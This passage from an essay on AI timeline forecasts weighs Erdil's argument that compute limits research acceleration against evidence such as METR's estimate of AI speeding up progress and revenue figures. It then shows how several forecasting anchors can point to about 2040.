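In 2025, Epoch AI published Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines. He doubts that AI research can accelerate very far on its own, because researchers need computing power to run experiments, not just ideas. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 revision had made a similar point about the benchmark results that surprised forecasters that year. The commenter argued that these results came mostly from fairly simple methods combined with enormous amounts of compute, so replacing the researchers with faster ones wouldn't have removed the main constraint.

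METR found that AI probably explains most of a doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic. This suggests that the constraint is looser than Erdil thinks, though a doubling is still far from explosive progress. Erdil has also underestimated commercial growth before. In a 2023 discussion, he described a future in which one AI company might earn about $30 billion a year after ten years, but in November 2026 the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion.

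A date of 2040 is compatible with several anchors. In the table's last column, training runs reach the long-horizon median in 2040 if growth slows after 2030. Someone who favours the medium-horizon anchor could also arrive at 2040 by expecting an earlier slowdown, strict regulation, or several years between the first suitable training run and machines that do everyone's work. Cotra's dates were for when a developer could afford to train the model. Hobbhahn allowed up to four more years for someone to build the model and for the economy to change, and full automation also requires robots.
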